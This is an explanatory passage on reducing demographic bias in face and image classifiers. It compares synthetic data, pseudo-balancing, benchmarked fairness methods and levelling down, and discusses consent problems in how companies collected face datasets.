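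Developers who can't get more photographs of a group can generate some. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, used an image generator that represents each face as a list of numbers. They took a face and some of its nearest neighbours with the same label, for example "eyeglasses", and blended their lists:

z = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + a₃z₃, where the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ are positive and add up to 1

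The generator turned z into a new face, which also received the label "eyeglasses". In the adaptive version, the program repeatedly checked which group had the lowest accuracy on images kept out of training and generated more faces for that group.

On the full CelebA training set, with groups defined by both gender and label, the adaptive version raised the lowest group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Generating faces without targeting a group left the lowest group's accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.8%. When the groups were men and women and the training set had 10,000 images, both versions raised the lower group's accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

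In pseudo-labelling, a model labels real, unlabelled photographs and then trains on the labels it is most confident about, so it can learn its own mistakes. In *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues tried to prevent this with pseudo-balancing. If the model confidently labels 7,000 faces "male" and 3,000 "female", the next round of training uses 3,000 of each.

The researchers retrained a public gender classifier on FairFace's pictures without the labels. The test set had 2,504 faces, mostly East Asian and half of them women. The table shows the percentage of faces classified correctly. The results with guessed labels use a confidence threshold of 0.9.

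| Training | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 73.3 | 97.9 | 48.6 |
| FairFace, guessed labels | 75.7 | 97.4 | 54.1 |
| FairFace, guessed labels, pseudo-balanced | 79.8 | 82.4 | 77.3 |
| FairFace, human labels | 87.5 | 95.4 | 79.7 |

Pseudo-balancing cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 49 points to 5, raising accuracy by 29 points for women and lowering it by 16 for men. The paper's abstract reports a 44.17% reduction, but that figure is the increase in the ratio of women's accuracy to men's, which rose from 49.63% to 93.80%. Training on the human labels produced higher accuracy for both groups but left a 16-point gap. An alternative method that adjusts the confidence threshold during training reached 83.4% overall accuracy when combined with pseudo-balancing, still below training on the human labels.

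The method also depends heavily on which images are in the unlabelled set. When the set contained only East Asian women, forcing equal numbers of "male" and "female" labels meant that half of the training images were labelled wrongly. Accuracy fell to 71.6%, compared with 81.3% without balancing. The method therefore needs a set with a reasonable mix of people, and FairFace has that mix only because crowd workers had labelled it.

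The table compares what developers need to know about the people in the pictures. For all of these methods, developers don't need to know which group a person in a new photograph belongs to.

| Method | Group information needed for training |
|---|---|
| Reweighting and resampling | The group of every training image |
| Balanced collection | The group of every candidate image, while collecting |
| Group DRO | The group of every training image |
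| Adversarial training | The group of every training image |
| Synthetic images for everyone | None |
| Synthetic images for the weakest group | The group of training and held-out images |
| Pseudo-balancing | None from people, but a varied pool of images |

Developers still need the group of each test image to find out whether any of this has worked.

### Which methods beat ordinary training

Researchers who propose a way to reduce bias usually compare it with ordinary training, but often put less effort into tuning the ordinary training. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned both equally in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They tested 13 methods on seven datasets, with a budget of 100 to 200 searches for good settings per method and dataset. All methods used the same small network, pretrained on ImageNet.

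Four of the seven datasets show people: CelebA (wavy hair), UTKFace (gender), FairFace (race) and FACET (whether a face is visible). HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k show skin conditions. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water, so its groups are backgrounds. On each dataset, Tan and colleagues tested whether each method did better or worse than ordinary training for the stronger and the weaker group. The table counts the datasets with each outcome for six of the methods.

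| Method | Both groups better | Only the weaker better | Both worse | Only the stronger better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrastive training | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The winner, RandAugment, randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images so that the network trains on more varied images. It isn't a fairness method and uses no group information. Tan and colleagues left out changes to colour because some of the groups were skin types. Contrastive training came second. It teaches a network to give similar features to images with the same label, whatever the person's group. None of the other methods beat ordinary training for both groups on more than three datasets.

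RandAugment's gains were often small. On CelebA, accuracy for the weaker group rose from 83.8% to 83.9%. On Fitzpatrick17k, the weaker group's AUC, the ranking measure used in the skin-lesion studies, rose from 88.4% to 90.2%, while on HAM10000 it did not measurably change. The accuracy gap between the groups widened on five of the seven datasets because the stronger group gained more, although Tan and colleagues describe these results as gains in parity. RandAugment is the best choice for maximizing the weaker group's accuracy, but usually not for minimizing the gap between groups.

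The size of the gains is consistent with Zietlow and colleagues' results on CelebA, where RandAugment raised the lower-scoring group's accuracy by 1.0 points, twice as much as their synthetic faces did. Using both raised it slightly more than RandAugment alone.

Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models on the same tasks, without training them on the datasets. Google's Gemma 3 identified gender in UTKFace with 97.3% accuracy and a gap of 0.9 points between racial groups, compared with 92.8% accuracy and a 2.3-point gap for the small network. But in identifying wavy hair in CelebA, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was only 68.8% accurate, compared with 86.6% for the small network. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the small network had learned from CelebA what its annotators meant by "wavy".

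Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Averaged over five datasets, LLaVA's gap grew from 3.9 points in its smallest version to 7.3 in its largest, while Gemma 3's shrank from 10.5 to 3.2. Gemma 3's middle-sized version had the smallest gap of all, at 2.1 points. Two methods for repairing CLIP had little effect. One narrowed its gap on CelebA from 16.0 to 13.7 points but lowered accuracy for the lower-accuracy group by a point. The benchmark did not include the largest commercial models.

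### Levelling down

Many of these repairs made groups more equal by making the system worse for everyone. On HAM10000, penalizing the gap between age groups reduced the difference in AUC from 4.1 to 3.1 points, but AUC fell for both groups, from 84.7% to 82.6% for the weaker one. This is worse than levelling down in the usual sense, where only the better-served group loses.

Zietlow and colleagues, most of them at Amazon's cloud business, had described the problem four years earlier. They tested seven kinds of fairness method on CelebA, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties on the gap between groups, and averaged the results over 13 labels. The methods improved the standard fairness scores, but every one of them lowered accuracy for both the better-served and the worse-served group. Only training with the team's own synthetic faces raised the worse-served group's accuracy.

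They explain this by splitting a group's error into three parts: noise in the labels (N), systematic error that remains even on the training images (B), and error that comes from generalising to new images (V). The gap between two groups is then

gap = | (N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B) |

A large network fits nearly all of its training images, and most image collections keep only one label per picture, so N and B are close to zero. What remains is

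gap ≈ | V_A − V_B |

A penalty on the training error can't directly reduce the accuracy gap between groups on new images, because there is almost no gap on the training images. It can still disrupt training enough to make the network less accurate overall, which often narrows the gap. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) illustrates this with coin tosses. If a system is right for 95% of group A and 85% of group B, and a developer replaces 40% of its yes-or-no answers with coin tosses, accuracy falls to 77% and 71%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.

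Sagawa and colleagues' results seem to contradict this because they studied different groups. Group DRO more than doubled accuracy for their worst group, but their groups combined gender with hair colour, and a strong spurious correlation had made ordinary training fail badly on one of them. Zietlow and colleagues mostly compared all men with all women, and no such correlation explained the difference. Zietlow and colleagues' own method also helped much more when they used the four finer groups. Group DRO is worth trying when developers can identify the spurious correlation, but is much less promising when one group is harder to label.

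Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a system by the accuracy of its worst-off group instead of the gap between groups. In 2023 Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed a related rule, which they call levelling up, that developers should set a minimum every group must reach. According to *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), worst-group training is about accuracy, while levelling up can set a minimum for whatever matters in the case at hand, such as the share of sick patients a system finds.

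A floor doesn't rule out levelling down either, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out. If two groups have hit rates of 95% and 85% and the floor is 80%, a new system with 83% and 81% passes, although both groups are worse off. Tan and colleagues' criterion prevents this by requiring that no group have a higher error than under ordinary training. Developers could apply both rules.

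*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) implements levelling up in software. The toolkit leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate confidence threshold for each group. It can, for example, choose the thresholds that give the highest accuracy while keeping every group's hit rate above a chosen minimum. It chooses them on held-out data, which avoids the problem Zietlow and colleagues identified. On census data, a decision tree trained with a rival toolkit had equal hit rates across groups on its training data but a gap of 8.8 points on new data. With OxonFair, the gap on new data was 1.1 points. Accuracy was 81% in both cases.

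Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't improve the model's scores, so a higher hit rate usually means more false alarms. The system also has to know or guess each new person's group. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, OxonFair improved results for both groups on only one of the six datasets it could handle.

### Where the additional faces come from

If the gap comes from poor generalisation, the most direct remedy is to collect more varied photographs of the people the system serves worst, which Zietlow and colleagues also recommend. But this requires those people to provide images of their faces, and companies have not always asked their permission.

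IBM built its Diversity in Faces collection from the same Flickr archive as FairFace. In March 2019 NBC News reported that neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures knew IBM was using the photographs for face recognition research. The photographers had published them under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. But these licences cover copyright, and they are granted by the photographer, not the person in the picture. IBM offered to remove photographs on request, but it did not publish a list of those in the collection, so few people could find out whether they were included.

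A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM under this law in 2020. They also sued companies that had obtained the collection, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In the IBM case, a federal judge in Chicago allowed the main claims to proceed. In October 2022, a judge in Seattle ruled for Amazon and Microsoft because the conduct at issue had not taken place mainly in Illinois. The Seattle ruling did not settle whether a company may use public photographs to make its systems fairer.

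Google instead collected new scans. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors were offering people $5 gift cards to have their faces scanned for the Pixel 4's face unlock feature. Workers said Google managers had told them to find people with darker skin, and that a leader at the staffing agency had sent them to homeless people in Atlanta, who were thought less likely to talk to the press. Some said they had been told to describe the scan as a game and to hurry people past the consent form. Google said it wanted the feature to work for a wide range of skin tones, and suspended the project to investigate.

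Google's aim was reasonable, since a phone that recognises dark-skinned owners less reliably is worse for them and perhaps less secure. But a signature obtained in this way isn't meaningful consent. In both cases, the burden of fixing the data fell on people from groups that earlier datasets had neglected, and they had little say in how companies would use their faces.

Casual Conversations and FHIBE, which both used paid participants, show that collecting data with consent is feasible. But FHIBE has only about a hundredth as many photographs as Diversity in Faces. Collections of this size are useful for testing a system but far too small to train a large one, so consent has changed bias measurement more than training. Developers still train most vision-language models on web images of people who were never asked for their consent.

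FHIBE's participants have the right to withdraw, which is also much easier to honour in a test set than in a training set. The owner of a test set can delete the photograph and publish a new version, whereas deleting a training photograph doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. US regulators have occasionally required companies to delete the models too. In January 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum, which the FTC accused of misleading users about face recognition, agreed to delete the models it had developed with their pictures.
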